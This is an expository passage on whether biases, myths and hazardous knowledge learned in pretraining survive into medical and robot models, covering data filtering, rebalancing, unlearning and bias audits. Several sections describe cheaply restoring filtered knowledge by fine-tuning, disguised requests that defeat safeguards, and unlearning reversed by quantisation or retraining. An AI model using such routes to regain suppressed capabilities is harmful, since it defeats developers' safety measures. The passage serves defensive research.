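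The models in the October study learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model fills in words, and have 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the pretraining data, and in the strictest version their close relatives too. Performance on viral proteins fell, most of all in the largest models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. But protein data is mostly public, and fine-tuning on the withheld families restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars.

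The protein study's results may differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* partly because it used more than four times as much fine-tuning data, about 1.3 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins improved its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins, raising the average correlation from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model given the same training still scored 0.091 higher. Permitted specialist data on a related subject can therefore restore some of the missing ability, even if Wikipedia articles can't.

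Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to make relearning slower. They use medicine as the test case again and remove the most medical fifth of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps on what remains, they take one step on some of the removed pages in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights + step size × slope of the loss on the medical pages

Ordinary training subtracts this term to make text more predictable to the model, so adding it makes medical text less predictable. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle column shows how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much higher each model's loss on biology questions was than the unfiltered model's before training on this text.

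| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up (millions) | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 | 0.59 |

Undoing DETER takes 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone, and DETER harms the model's performance in biology less than token filtering does. Yet that fine-tuning amounts to only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the number used in pretraining. DETER also makes a classifier's mistakes more harmful. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless page, filtering only removes the page from the training data, but using it for suppression also trains the model against its content.

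The document-filtered model in this table caught up after 100,000 tokens, whereas those in *Deep Ignorance* stayed behind for 305 million. The two studies differed in subject, model size and what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which probably depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model picks up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions. Even in the DETER experiments, long after the suppressed model had caught up on predicting medical papers, it was worse at answering medical questions than the document-filtered model.

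A developer of medical models does much the same thing as the attacker in these experiments, but for good reasons and with more data. The German medical corpus described earlier has 7.3 million documents. No filter tested so far would stop a base model from learning medicine when it is later trained on that much medical text, and the developer wants the model to learn it.

Filtering may be more useful if a developer removes lay medical pages from the web data and then teaches medicine only from vetted sources. Rathi and Radford suggest that restoring withheld knowledge should be reasonably cheap for a developer. However, their experiments measured models' medical knowledge, not whether a model would end up with fewer myths.

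### Why stereotypes slip through

A filter could at least find false beliefs one at a time. A classifier could learn to recognise the claim that Black people have thicker skin, although it would have to leave in the pages that debunk it. Filtering can't help with true facts that doctors need, such as lethal doses.

A stereotype can come from the proportions of sentences in a corpus, even if no single sentence expresses it. For example, a corpus might have 10 million sentences about surgeons, 8 million with "he" and 2 million with "she". A harm filter would keep sentences like "The surgeon washed his hands", because they are neither false nor offensive. Equalising the numbers by deletion would remove 6 million ordinary sentences, more than half of the total. Suppression as in DETER would be worse, because it would train the model against those sentences. It is also unclear which sentences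 to delete or suppress, since counts of diseases and racial groups in the Pile predicted models' racial associations poorly.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and tendencies. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise facts because these come from a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. In other studies they cite, models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour, even after safety training. If the hypothesis is right, filtering would do little about the personas that bad medical advice seems to bring out, since those also draw on many kinds of text.

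### Rebalancing the data

A developer can keep the subject and change the proportions. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested this on more than 150 models of the same type as CLIP, the encoder behind the robot arm that packed faces into boxes. They trained each on a billion image-text pairs from the web collection WebLI and looked at two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general lean towards one group, such as a model that finds "man" a better label than "woman" for pictures that show neither. Association bias links a group to something else:

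association bias = largest value of | P(occupation | man) − P(occupation | woman) |

If 6 percent of the pictures of men and 2 percent of the pictures of women show pilots, the gap for pilots is 4 percentage points. The balancing method removes or reweights examples until both kinds of bias in the data are small.

To see how long the benefit lasts, the team switched between the original and the balanced data partway through training. Representation bias depended on which data came last, even if that was only the final tenth of training, so a short period at the end could correct the bias or bring it back. Association bias changed gradually with the share of training spent on each kind of data, regardless of order.

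Both stages used web data and the same training method, so this only approximates a test of specialist fine-tuning. It still suggests that stereotypes about occupations are the harder of the two to change. If so, a brief round of balanced training would leave most of such a stereotype in place, and a balanced base model would lose its advantage only slowly if the specialist data were skewed.

Balancing can miss indirect associations. Even if the data shows as many women as men among pilots, cockpits look like machines, and if machines appear mostly with men elsewhere, the model may still connect pilots with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried balancing many such intermediate objects too. This reduced representation bias further, but association bias was worse than when they balanced only occupations, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once. Balancing also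 tended to improve image classification but worsen the matching of images with captions, though better data and a newer model design seemed to make up for the losses. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to make a model fair in use.

Google DeepMind has since applied the method to the pretraining data for SigLIP 2, a widely available encoder (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). One version had a representation bias of 7.3, compared with 35.5 for the original SigLIP. Those scores describe the encoder before anyone builds a robot or medical model on it. Robot developers often freeze the encoder, so a robot could inherit much of the improvement, along with any associations that balancing did not remove.

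Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a pipeline that clearly reduced stereotypes in a text collection, but fine-tuning three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the cleaned text gave inconsistent results. Much of the apparent improvement may have come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the cleaning. This fits the finding in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) that instruction training makes models sound more expert when writing as different people but mostly doesn't change which demographic groups sound more expert than others.

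The clearest evidence that the effects of rebalancing pretraining data can last through fine-tuning comes from medical imaging studies that added synthetic images of people who were rare in the data. Adding such examples may be easier than breaking a link between two things that appear together millions of times in the data.

### Removing bad robot demonstrations

Robot datasets are small enough to examine one recording at a time. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, describe a way to find the demonstrations that make a robot fail. They train the robot on all of them, let it attempt the task about 25 times, and mark each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how much each demonstration contributed to what the robot did:

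score of a demonstration = average over attempts of (result × how far the demonstration made the robot's actions more likely)

A demonstration gets a negative score if it mainly encouraged the actions the robot took in failed attempts. The team estimates how much each demonstration encouraged those actions with an approximation called an influence function, which avoids retraining the robot once for every demonstration. They then remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and train the robot again.

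In one task, a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it upwards if another book lay on top and straight out otherwise. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but pulling straight out usually appeared with a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled straight out and knocked down the book on top. It succeeded in only 44 percent of 25 attempts. After CUPID removed the demonstrations that caused the failures, success rose to 84 percent. A competing method identified the stacked book, rather than the background, as the cause. Selecting smooth, consistent demonstrations hardly helped, because pulling straight out was the smoother movement.

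CUPID cleans specialist data, not pretraining data, but it can still help models with web pretraining. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on data that CUPID had selected for a simpler robot model, and π0 did better at two other tasks, tying a rope and tucking away a box. Its broad pretraining had not prevented poor demonstrations from affecting its performance.

The same approach could in principle find demonstrations that reinforce a stereotype, but only if someone scores the robot's attempts for stereotyping. A robot that always hands the clipboard to the man still completes its task, so CUPID would count every attempt as a success and keep the demonstrations that reinforced this behavior. If the behavior came from a frozen image encoder, there might be no demonstration to remove.

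## Can unwanted content be unlearned after training?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. It suits a hospital or robot maker that receives a finished base model and can't repeat the pretraining. Researchers have used it to suppress specific behaviours in robot models, with some loss of skill, and to stop language models from favouring stereotyped sentences. It works less well on false medical facts, which are hard to separate from true ones. Many unlearning methods also seem to hide knowledge without removing it. None of the robot or medical studies below tried to remove a stereotype learned from the web.

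### What to forget and what to keep

An unlearning method usually starts with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should still do well. Robot researchers sometimes add a boundary set of examples that closely resemble the forget set but show behaviour the model should keep. Suppose a robot sometimes grasps a red cup when told to pick up the blue one. The forget set would contain recordings of this mistake, and the retain set would contain recordings of other tasks. The boundary set would include similar scenes in which the user asks for the red cup. Without the boundary set, the robot might learn to avoid red cups altogether.

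In principle, the best method is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set, the data it should unlearn. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats this retrained model as the ideal that methods needing less computation should imitate. A method therefore has to remove the forget set's influence and preserve the model's other abilities, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has forgotten the forget set but is useless.

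### Running training backwards

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It minimises

L = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the unwanted answer y after the prompt x. DETER, the suppression method described in the previous section, takes the same kind of step during pretraining. As p approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show that it can keep pushing the weights just as hard after the model has forgotten an example. In their experiments, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish.

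Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

L = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss can't fall below zero. Its slope is the slope from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

At the start, p equals p₀ and the weight is 1, so both methods take the same first step. The weight then falls as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. If the constant β is 1, the weight is 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as at the start, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely.

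Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to erase 10 percent of the authors, while NPO combined with training on the retain set gave reasonable results even at 50 percent. Invented authors are fairly easy to erase, though, because little else the model knows depends on them.

### Conflicting updates

The forget and retain sets often require opposite changes to the same weight. In the two-weight model from earlier, w1 multiplies the severity of an injury and w2 multiplies an input for the patient's ethnic group, so w2 should be 0. If the forget set contains members of the group whose injuries have a severity of 1, both inputs are 1, and a step that lowers the model's output for these patients lowers both weights equally. In some small unit, this step is (−2, −2). Earlier steps have already made w1 slightly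 too low, so the step for the retain set, which contains patients outside the group, is (1, 0).

Adding the two steps gives (−1, −2). The unwanted weight falls, but w1 also falls further, which makes the doses for everyone else worse. The steps conflict because their dot product, (−2 × 1) + (−2 × 0) = −2, is negative.

A technique called PCGrad removes the part of each step that works against the other. The forget step becomes (0, −2) and the retain step becomes (0.5, −0.5). Their sum, (0.5, −2.5), lowers w2 and repairs w1.

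This works neatly because the model has a separate weight for the ethnic group. If one weight encoded both severity and group, the two steps would be exact opposites and PCGrad would cancel both. The forget step also has no mechanism to stop w2 at 0, so with enough further training, the model would start to undertreat the group it used to overtreat.

### Editing three parts of a robot model

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) applies these ideas to OpenVLA, which has three main parts. An image encoder processes the camera picture, a projector converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model predicts the robot's movements. An unwanted action can depend on all three. Editing only the encoder may weaken the visual trigger but leave the language model's tendency to predict the unwanted movement. Editing only the language model may leave a faulty link between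 image and instruction in the projector.

VLA-Forget works in three stages. First, it selects the encoder layers that strongly affect the forget set and whose forget and retain updates point in different directions, and trains small LoRA matrices in those layers to weaken the visual trigger. It then does the same in the projector to break the link between the image and the instruction. Last, it edits the upper layers of the language model to suppress the remaining unwanted behavior, adding more layers only if the robot has not yet forgotten enough. Because the original weights stay frozen, a developer can undo the change.

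Leaving out the constants that balance the terms, each stage minimises

loss = error on the retain set + change in visual features − error on the forget set − distance from the old behaviour on the forget set

The second term covers the retain and boundary sets, so that the robot sees ordinary scenes as it did before. The last term pushes the model away from its old response, so that the response is less likely to return. PCGrad reduces conflicts between the terms' gradients.

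The table shows results for OpenVLA on tasks from Open X-Embodiment, the large pool of robot recordings. SSD and SalUn are unlearning methods that other researchers developed for image models. The accuracy columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost in predicting the recorded movements. Violations are errors such as making a forbidden movement or targeting the wrong object.

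| Method | Accuracy lost on forget set | Accuracy lost on retain set | Task success (%) | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 70 | 28 | 68 | 17 |
| SalUn | 76 | 26 | 71 | 12 |
| Gradient ascent | 89 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| NPO | 83 | 23 | 74 | 8 |
| VLA-Forget | 88 | 21 | 78 | 5 |

Gradient ascent and VLA-Forget forgot about equally well. Both also scored 93 on a measure based on the model's error on the forget set, which is not the percentage of behaviour forgotten. But after gradient ascent the robot completed only 40 percent of its tasks, and its violation rate may be low partly because it could do so little. After VLA-Forget it completed 78 percent, though its accuracy on movements it was supposed to keep fell by 21 points. The comparison does not include the original model's success rate, so it is unclear how much skill the robot lost overall.

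Editing a single part worked less well than editing all three. Editing only the encoder gave 65 percent success and 12 percent violations, while editing only the language model gave 74 percent and 8 percent. Editing the projector and the language model but not the encoder gave 77 percent and 6 percent, almost as good as editing all three. Results typically varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so the evidence that the encoder needs editing is weak, at least for the behaviours in this study.

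Those behaviours, which included responding to one particular object or moving towards a person's hand, came from robot data, and the team could pick out examples for a forget set. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also edits a robot model's weights, but to remove recurring hallucinated behaviour. Neither paper targets a stereotype from the web. If a stereotype about faces is in an image encoder that robot training left frozen, the encoder stage might matter most.

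### Why forgotten behaviour returns after quantisation

Developers often quantise a model before they install it on a robot, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Quantising can reverse unlearning, because unlearning may change each weight only slightly. Suppose the quantised model can store only multiples of 0.1, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. If this happens to most of the edited weights, the quantised model is almost the same as it would have been without unlearning.

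Ranjan and Polyzou tested unlearned models after reducing their weights to 4 bits, which allows each weight only 16 values. This raised the violation rate from 5 to 16 percent for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, from 8 to 13 percent with NPO and from 5 to 8 percent with VLA-Forget. The increase may have been smaller with VLA-Forget because that method concentrates its changes in a few layers. A developer who tests only the full-precision model would miss the increase.

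### Erasing patients and false facts

Much of the work on medical unlearning concerns patients who withdraw consent for the use of their records. Those records are specialist data, but the experiments show how hard it is to remove one piece of medical knowledge without damaging related knowledge. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 model on 8,820 published patient notes and on questions about them. An AI model wrote the questions, eight per patient and 70,560 in all, and the team kept a quarter of them out of training. They then used four methods to try to make the model forget between 5 and 25 percent of the patients.

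When the patients to be forgotten were chosen at random, the methods mostly failed. Two of them made the model forget hardly anything. The other two, which rely on gradient ascent, left the model repeating the same words, one at every size of forget set and the other once the set reached 20 percent of patients.

The results changed when all the erased patients had the same kind of disease. The two gentler methods now removed more of the targeted information as the forget set grew, but they also made the model worse at answering questions about similar patients who were not meant to be erased. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance on questions about the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 when the erased cancer patients made up 5 percent of all patients to 0.37 when they made up 25 percent. For patients with other diseases, performance stayed at 0.90 or above.

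Davoudi and colleagues show that unlearning large groups of patients can erode a model's knowledge of others with the same condition. Large batches of deletion requests could therefore worsen its answers about people who never asked for deletion. The paper concludes that unlearning individual patients has the same effect, but the experiments don't quite show that, because the smallest forget set contained 441 patients and the largest contained 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients.

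One response is to work out what a patient has in common with others before erasing that patient's data. Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, organise chest X-ray data by institution, patient, study and report section. To erase one study, for example, their method removes the directions in the model's weights that distinguish it from the patient's other studies and keeps what the studies share. This produced a larger gap between forgotten and retained material than the other methods they tested.

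False facts resemble inherited content more closely than private details do, and they proved harder to erase. In *From Learning to Unlearning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, on false facts about skin conditions and another on private details about invented patients. They then tried five unlearning methods on each copy. The table shows how closely the model's answers matched the wording of the training answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. A good method should lower the scores for false facts and private details and leave the other two scores unchanged.

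| Stage | False facts | Other skin questions | Private details | Other scan questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning them | 32.1 | 35.4 | 19.4 | 8.0 |
| After learning them | 48.6 | 58.5 | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| After training to say "I don't know" | 48.9 | 62.4 | 25.5 | 77.6 |
| After gradient ascent with a retain set | 16.1 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 76.9 |

Training the model to say "I don't know" removed most of the private details but had no effect on the false facts. Gradient ascent lowered the score for false facts to half of what it was before the model learned them. The score for other skin questions also fell below its starting point, which looks more like general damage than selective forgetting.

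Xu and colleagues blame the variety of the skin images. Another likely reason is that a wrong diagnosis shares nearly all its words and concepts with the right one, whereas a patient's phone number has nothing to do with medicine. The model was trained on these false facts only during a short round of fine-tuning, so a myth repeated on thousands of web pages in its training data would probably be even harder to isolate.

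### Keeping only medicine

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, avoid the need for a list of unwanted content. They specify what the model should keep, such as answering medical questions, and make it forget everything else. The model writes text of its own, which stands in for everything it knows, and training makes that text less likely while rewarding good medical answers:

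loss = λ × average log p(self-written text) − (1 − λ) × average log p(medical answers)

The constant λ balances forgetting the unwanted content against keeping the rest. The first term pushes the model's predictions towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. When the finished model's output is close to uniform, a separate check replaces it with a fixed refusal.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small general-purpose model. Each range covers two sets of harmful requests. The disguised versions add wording meant to get past a model's safeguards.

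| Version | Medical multiple-choice score (%) | Harmful replies to plain requests (%) | Harmful replies to disguised requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9 | 2.0–4.6 | 10.2–18.1 |
| Medical fine-tuning | 45.0 | 9.0–18.9 | 58.9–60.3 |
| Medical fine-tuning plus safety training | 50.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 44.7 | 0 | 0.1–0.2 |

The second and third rows add to the evidence on lost safeguards. Sasaki and colleagues did the medical fine-tuning themselves, so they didn't have to guess how a published model was made. Medical training increased harmful replies to plain requests in all four general models they tested. Adding safety training to the medical training prevented this increase, but the two OLMo models still gave harmful replies to 20 to 29 percent of disguised requests.

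Exclusive Unlearning was safer than either, but it produced a much narrower model. Llama-3.2-3B solved 18.5 percent of a set of arithmetic word problems before unlearning and none afterwards. A hospital might accept that loss in a tool that only answers medical questions. But a robot's planner needs broad knowledge of everyday objects and situations, so its developer would struggle to define what to keep.

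The method is also unlikely to remove medical stereotypes. Sasaki and colleagues found that the model partly kept general knowledge close to medicine, such as health and biology, and forgot harmful requests because they were far from it. A false belief about Black patients' pain falls within medicine, the domain the method protects, and so does a question about lethal opioid doses. The harmful requests in these tests were mostly more general.

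### Unlearning a stereotype

For social bias, the aim itself has to change. Deleting the link between "nurse" and "she" altogether would leave a model that can't talk about female nurses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, instead try to make a word equally likely whichever group the sentence mentions:

p(word | context with group A) = p(word | context with group B)

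The BiasUnlearn method uses StereoSet, a collection of paired sentences about gender, profession, race and religion. One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. BiasUnlearn applies NPO to the stereotypical sentences, which form the forget set, and uses the others as the retain set. A third term in the loss keeps the model close to the original on unrelated text.

Both main terms push in the same direction, so training can overshoot and reverse the bias, as in the two-weight example. To prevent this, the team mixes some of the contradicting sentences into the forget set. If a type of bias reverses during training, the program swaps the two sets for that type.

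StereoSet measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped sentence, and 50 percent is ideal. BiasUnlearn lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 67.7 to 51.7 percent and Mistral 7B's from 65.2 to 49.9, with little change in how well they modelled ordinary language. It also worked on a second benchmark that was not part of its training, where Llama 3's preference for stereotyped sentences about religion fell from 74.3 to 52.4 percent. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also reports fewer stereotyped choices in two 7-billion-parameter models, using a method that changes their internal activations.

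A model that scores 50 may still have stereotypes. For example, it could score 50 by always choosing the stereotype about nurses and always rejecting the one about engineers.

The most relevant result for specialist models is that unlearning done on a base model could be transferred to its fine-tuned version. Liu and colleagues trained the LoRA weights on a base model, then added them to the version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In Llama 3, this lowered the score from 66.0 to 50.8 percent, about as well as unlearning the fine-tuned model directly. The base and fine-tuned models must therefore store these associations in similar ways, which is good evidence that the associations came from pretraining and survived fine-tuning.

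Liu and colleagues go further and suggest that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased. The occupation classifiers described earlier contradict this, because debiasing their base model hardly changed the finished classifiers. Training a model to follow instructions also differs from training it on years of hospital records, and Liu and colleagues did not transfer the repair to a medical or robot model.

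### Can a diffuse association have a forget set?

Ideally, a model would be retrained without the forget set, but this requires knowing which training examples to leave out. No such set exists for a stereotype that comes from the proportions of millions of ordinary sentences. BiasUnlearn avoids this problem by using sentences that express the stereotype. If a few thousand of these are enough to weaken the idea that nurses are women, nobody needs to know which web pages the model learned it from.

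This approach depends on what the examples cover, and Liu and colleagues note that the existing collections leave out many countries, ethnic groups and religions. Related biases may also share features inside the model, so correcting one can shift another. An association can be spread across many features, which may be why switching off a few race-related ones did little in the medical experiments described earlier.

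Medicine also needs a different target, because equal probabilities would be wrong for a disease that is more common in one group. To correct a model that describes almost every sarcoidosis patient as Black, a developer would need to train it towards the true share of patients, if reliable figures exist. Equal treatment is a better target for decisions in which the patient's group should not matter, such as pain relief for the same fracture.

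For a robot arm, the forget set could be recordings of its own stereotyped choices, such as handing the clipboard to the man when asked to find the doctor. The retain set could be matching scenes in which it hands the clipboard to the woman. But choosing each person equally often would be a poor goal for a command to pack the "criminal", because the arm should not pack anyone. For such commands, the retain set would have to show the arm staying still or asking for clarification.

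### Hidden or removed?

A model that no longer gives the unwanted answer may still contain the knowledge behind it. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 13 unlearning methods on a small vision-language model that could name celebrities in photographs. The model had to forget three people and still recognise seven others. After one method, gradient ascent, it could name none of the ten. The best method, which edits only the image encoder, made the model forget the three almost completely, and it still named the others 99 percent of the time.

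Lin and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten knowledge was gone, and concluded that many of the methods hide it rather than remove it. Some stopped the model from producing a name but seemed to leave part of the visual association in place. A robot could still act on that association. Ranjan and Polyzou leave open whether VLA-Forget removes knowledge or only suppresses the movement.

Knowledge hidden by unlearning can return when someone trains the model again. Sasaki and colleagues found that later fine-tuning on ordinary data brought back harmful replies, and they recommend Exclusive Unlearning only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards. This rules out a base model that a hospital then adapts to its own records. In some tests, filtering the pretraining data held up under much more subsequent training, but specialist developers can rarely do this. Making unlearning the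 last training step reduces the chance that hidden content returns, but every later update would require new tests and perhaps another round of unlearning.

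## How can a specialist model be tested for inherited behaviour?

A developer can test a specialist model by giving it and its base model the same inputs, changing one detail at a time, and comparing how their outputs change. Ordinary benchmarks rarely work this way, and a model can do well on them while still inferring things from people's faces that a face can't show. A robot's movements also need testing, because models that refuse a dangerous request in text often carry it out when they control a robot arm.

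### A test procedure

The tester starts by listing associations that the base model might have learned. The tester can look for them by having the base model complete sentences about people or choose between people in photographs. If outsiders can search the pretraining data, word counts may suggest more, although counts in the Pile predicted racial associations poorly.

The list should fit the model's job, because a model can be fair in one field and biased in another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on 12 datasets from nine fields. On a fairness scale where 1 is best, GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 for recommending films but 0.36 for clinical questions in which the patient's sex or ethnicity varied. Models that were accurate on neutral versions of a task were not always fair.

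The tester then writes matched inputs for each association, identical except for one detail. Some of these are controls. One adds an irrelevant detail, since any extra text may change a model's answer, as it did for the base model in the triage audit. Another changes something that should matter, such as the severity of an injury, to catch a model that gives everyone the same answer.

Running the base and fine-tuned models on the same inputs shows what fine-tuning changed. Some developers also release the pretrained model from before instruction and safety training. Testing all three versions helps separate the possible causes of a bias.

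| Pretrained model | General model after safety training | Specialist model | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | Biased | The specialist model inherited the bias |
| Biased | Not biased | Biased | Fine-tuning removed a safeguard |
| Not biased | Not biased | Biased | The specialist data taught the bias |
| Biased | Biased | Not biased | Fine-tuning overwrote the bias or stopped it affecting the output |

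The table gives starting points, not proof, because biased specialist data could also produce either of the first two patterns.

The tester repeats these tests after each change to the system, including a new prompt, an unlearning step or compression. Compression, for example, can bring back behaviour that unlearning had removed. The last round should therefore use the exact version that will run in the hospital or on the robot.

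### A clinical case

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a medical model recommends weaker pain relief for Black patients with a broken wrist. The tester takes, say, 1,000 written cases and tests four versions of each: the original, one that calls the patient white, one that calls the patient Black, and one that adds only that the patient arrived on a weekday. The model chooses from a fixed list of treatments, so nobody has to interpret its wording.

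The specialist model recommends weaker relief for only the Black version of the patient in 45 cases, and for only the white version in 15. The other 940 pairs get equally strong relief. The net difference is

(45 − 15) / 1,000 = 3 percentage points

If race made no difference, the 60 changed cases would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Adding the weekday changes 20 cases in one direction and 18 in the other, so extra text alone does not explain the result.

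The tester then runs the other two versions of the model. The pretrained version splits 50 to 20, and the general version, which has had safety training, splits 16 to 14. This pattern fits the explanation that safety training reduced the bias and medical fine-tuning undid that work. To check whether the medical records taught the bias instead, the developer could fine-tune the general model again on records balanced so that Black and white patients with the same injury received the same treatment. If the bias remained, the original records would be an unlikely source.

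### A robot case

A tester could tell a robot to hand a clipboard to the doctor when a man and a woman in identical scrubs are standing equally far from its arm. The man and woman swap places halfway through the trials. The tester also repeats the instruction with "nurse" and "person" in place of "doctor". To check that the robot can follow directions at all, the tester tells it to hand the clipboard to the person on the left.

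Suppose the robot moves towards the man in 205 of 400 trials for "person", 270 for "doctor" and 140 for "nurse", and towards the woman in nearly all the rest. The tester counts the first movement towards someone, even if the robot then drops the clipboard. The change in these counts from word to word is evidence of a stereotype. As with the blocks with faces, an even split would not have made the "doctor" trials acceptable, because nothing in the scene showed who the doctor was.

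Comparing the robot with its base model is harder here because the base model only outputs text. The tester can show the base model the same camera images and ask who should get the clipboard. If it also picks the man, the result is consistent with inheritance. A better test would be to fine-tune a different base model on the same recordings and check whether the preference changes.

### Equal treatment can still be unsafe

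Many fairness tests compare how often a model gives each group a bad outcome, so a robot that picks strangers at random would pass. *FairLens* also penalises a model for answering when it has no basis to. It pairs 1,505 photographs of faces with 38 multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and healthcare. For 21 of the questions, such as whether the person is in pain, or is more likely to be a doctor or a nurse, the right answer is "cannot tell". Most of the others state the relevant facts, and the model should answer from them. The model's soundness score is the share of its answers that are right.

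Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the eight general VLMs in the test, assigned a role or status in 99.0 percent of cases where it should have said that it could not tell. This rate varied by no more than 0.7 percentage points between demographic groups, the smallest gap of any model. Ranking the models by this gap alone would put Llama-3.2-Vision first, although its soundness score on the healthcare questions was 4.4 percent. It also had the largest gap between groups in how often it gave unfavourable answers.

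A small gap between groups can also be a large ratio. In healthcare, InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers about 0.9 percent of the time for Black faces and 0.1 percent for Asian faces. The gap is 0.8 percentage points, but the rate for Black faces is nine times as high. That ratio is uncertain, because with 171 Asian faces and six relevant questions, 0.1 percent is about one answer. An audit should therefore report the soundness score, the gap, the ratio and the number of answers each is based on.

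### Refusals and neutral answers

Models with strong safeguards often refuse to answer ordinary bias tests. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) gave five vision-language models prompts from four such benchmarks. Refusal rates ranged from 35 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark. Refusing to guess a stranger's job is good behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model would answer if specialist training removed the refusal.

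To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues attached a photograph as if it showed the user, then asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. No model refused. The stories more often featured mechanics when the photograph showed a man and nurses when it showed a woman. Someone testing a medical model could use the same method by attaching different patients' photographs to the same question about migraine.

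They conclude that all 20 models they tested were biased, but some of the scores are too low to support that. In one task, another AI model judged whether the explanation for a man or the one for a woman was more technical. With about 100 independent comparisons per term, an unbiased model would score about 4 by chance on the usual version of their measure. Fifteen of the 20 models scored lower than that for gender. The scores for stories ranged from 14 to 48.

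A neutral answer can hide an association. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four VLMs images of workers whose sex was not visible. Three of the models almost always wrote about "the person" when asked for a description. But when the researchers required them to guess the worker's sex, the models mostly chose "male", even for jobs held mainly by women. They guessed "male" for 88 to 97 percent of the hairdressers, although about 92 percent of US hairdressers are women.

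To see what the models held internally, the researchers compared the activations for each small patch of an image with words linked to men or women. They took the 20 closest words and calculated

score = (words linked to women − words linked to men) / 20

If 14 of the 20 words are linked to women, the score is (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4. For hairdressers and florists, the scores leaned female in the middle layers of the network and dropped sharply near the output, where the models predicted "male". A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training had a similar pattern with a smaller drop, which suggests that the associations date from pretraining.

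Internal tests like this are useful for robots because a controller can take its input straight from an encoder. In that case, a polite description from the VLM is weak evidence of what reaches the arm. The tests can also reveal details that a behavioural test must control for. For instance, a pink hat cut the male signal for construction workers by about half, so the two people in the clipboard test need to wear clothes of the same colour.

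A score of this kind measures how close two things are inside a model, not whether the model uses the link. Marin-Llobet and colleagues have some evidence that it does. Adding a female direction to the activations changed a model's guess from male to female, while adding a random one did not. This does not show that the direction would affect a diagnosis or a robot's movement. A negative result is also weak evidence, because a linear probe can miss information stored in another form. Internal tests are best used to decide which behaviours to test next.

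### Judging a scene and acting in it

The best-known tests of robots' judgement are the ASIMOV benchmarks from Google DeepMind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which a model receives a situation and an instruction, such as leaving a freshly mopped school hallway without a warning sign, and decides whether the instruction is undesirable. The best result, with written rules in the prompt, matched human judgement 84.3 percent of the time.

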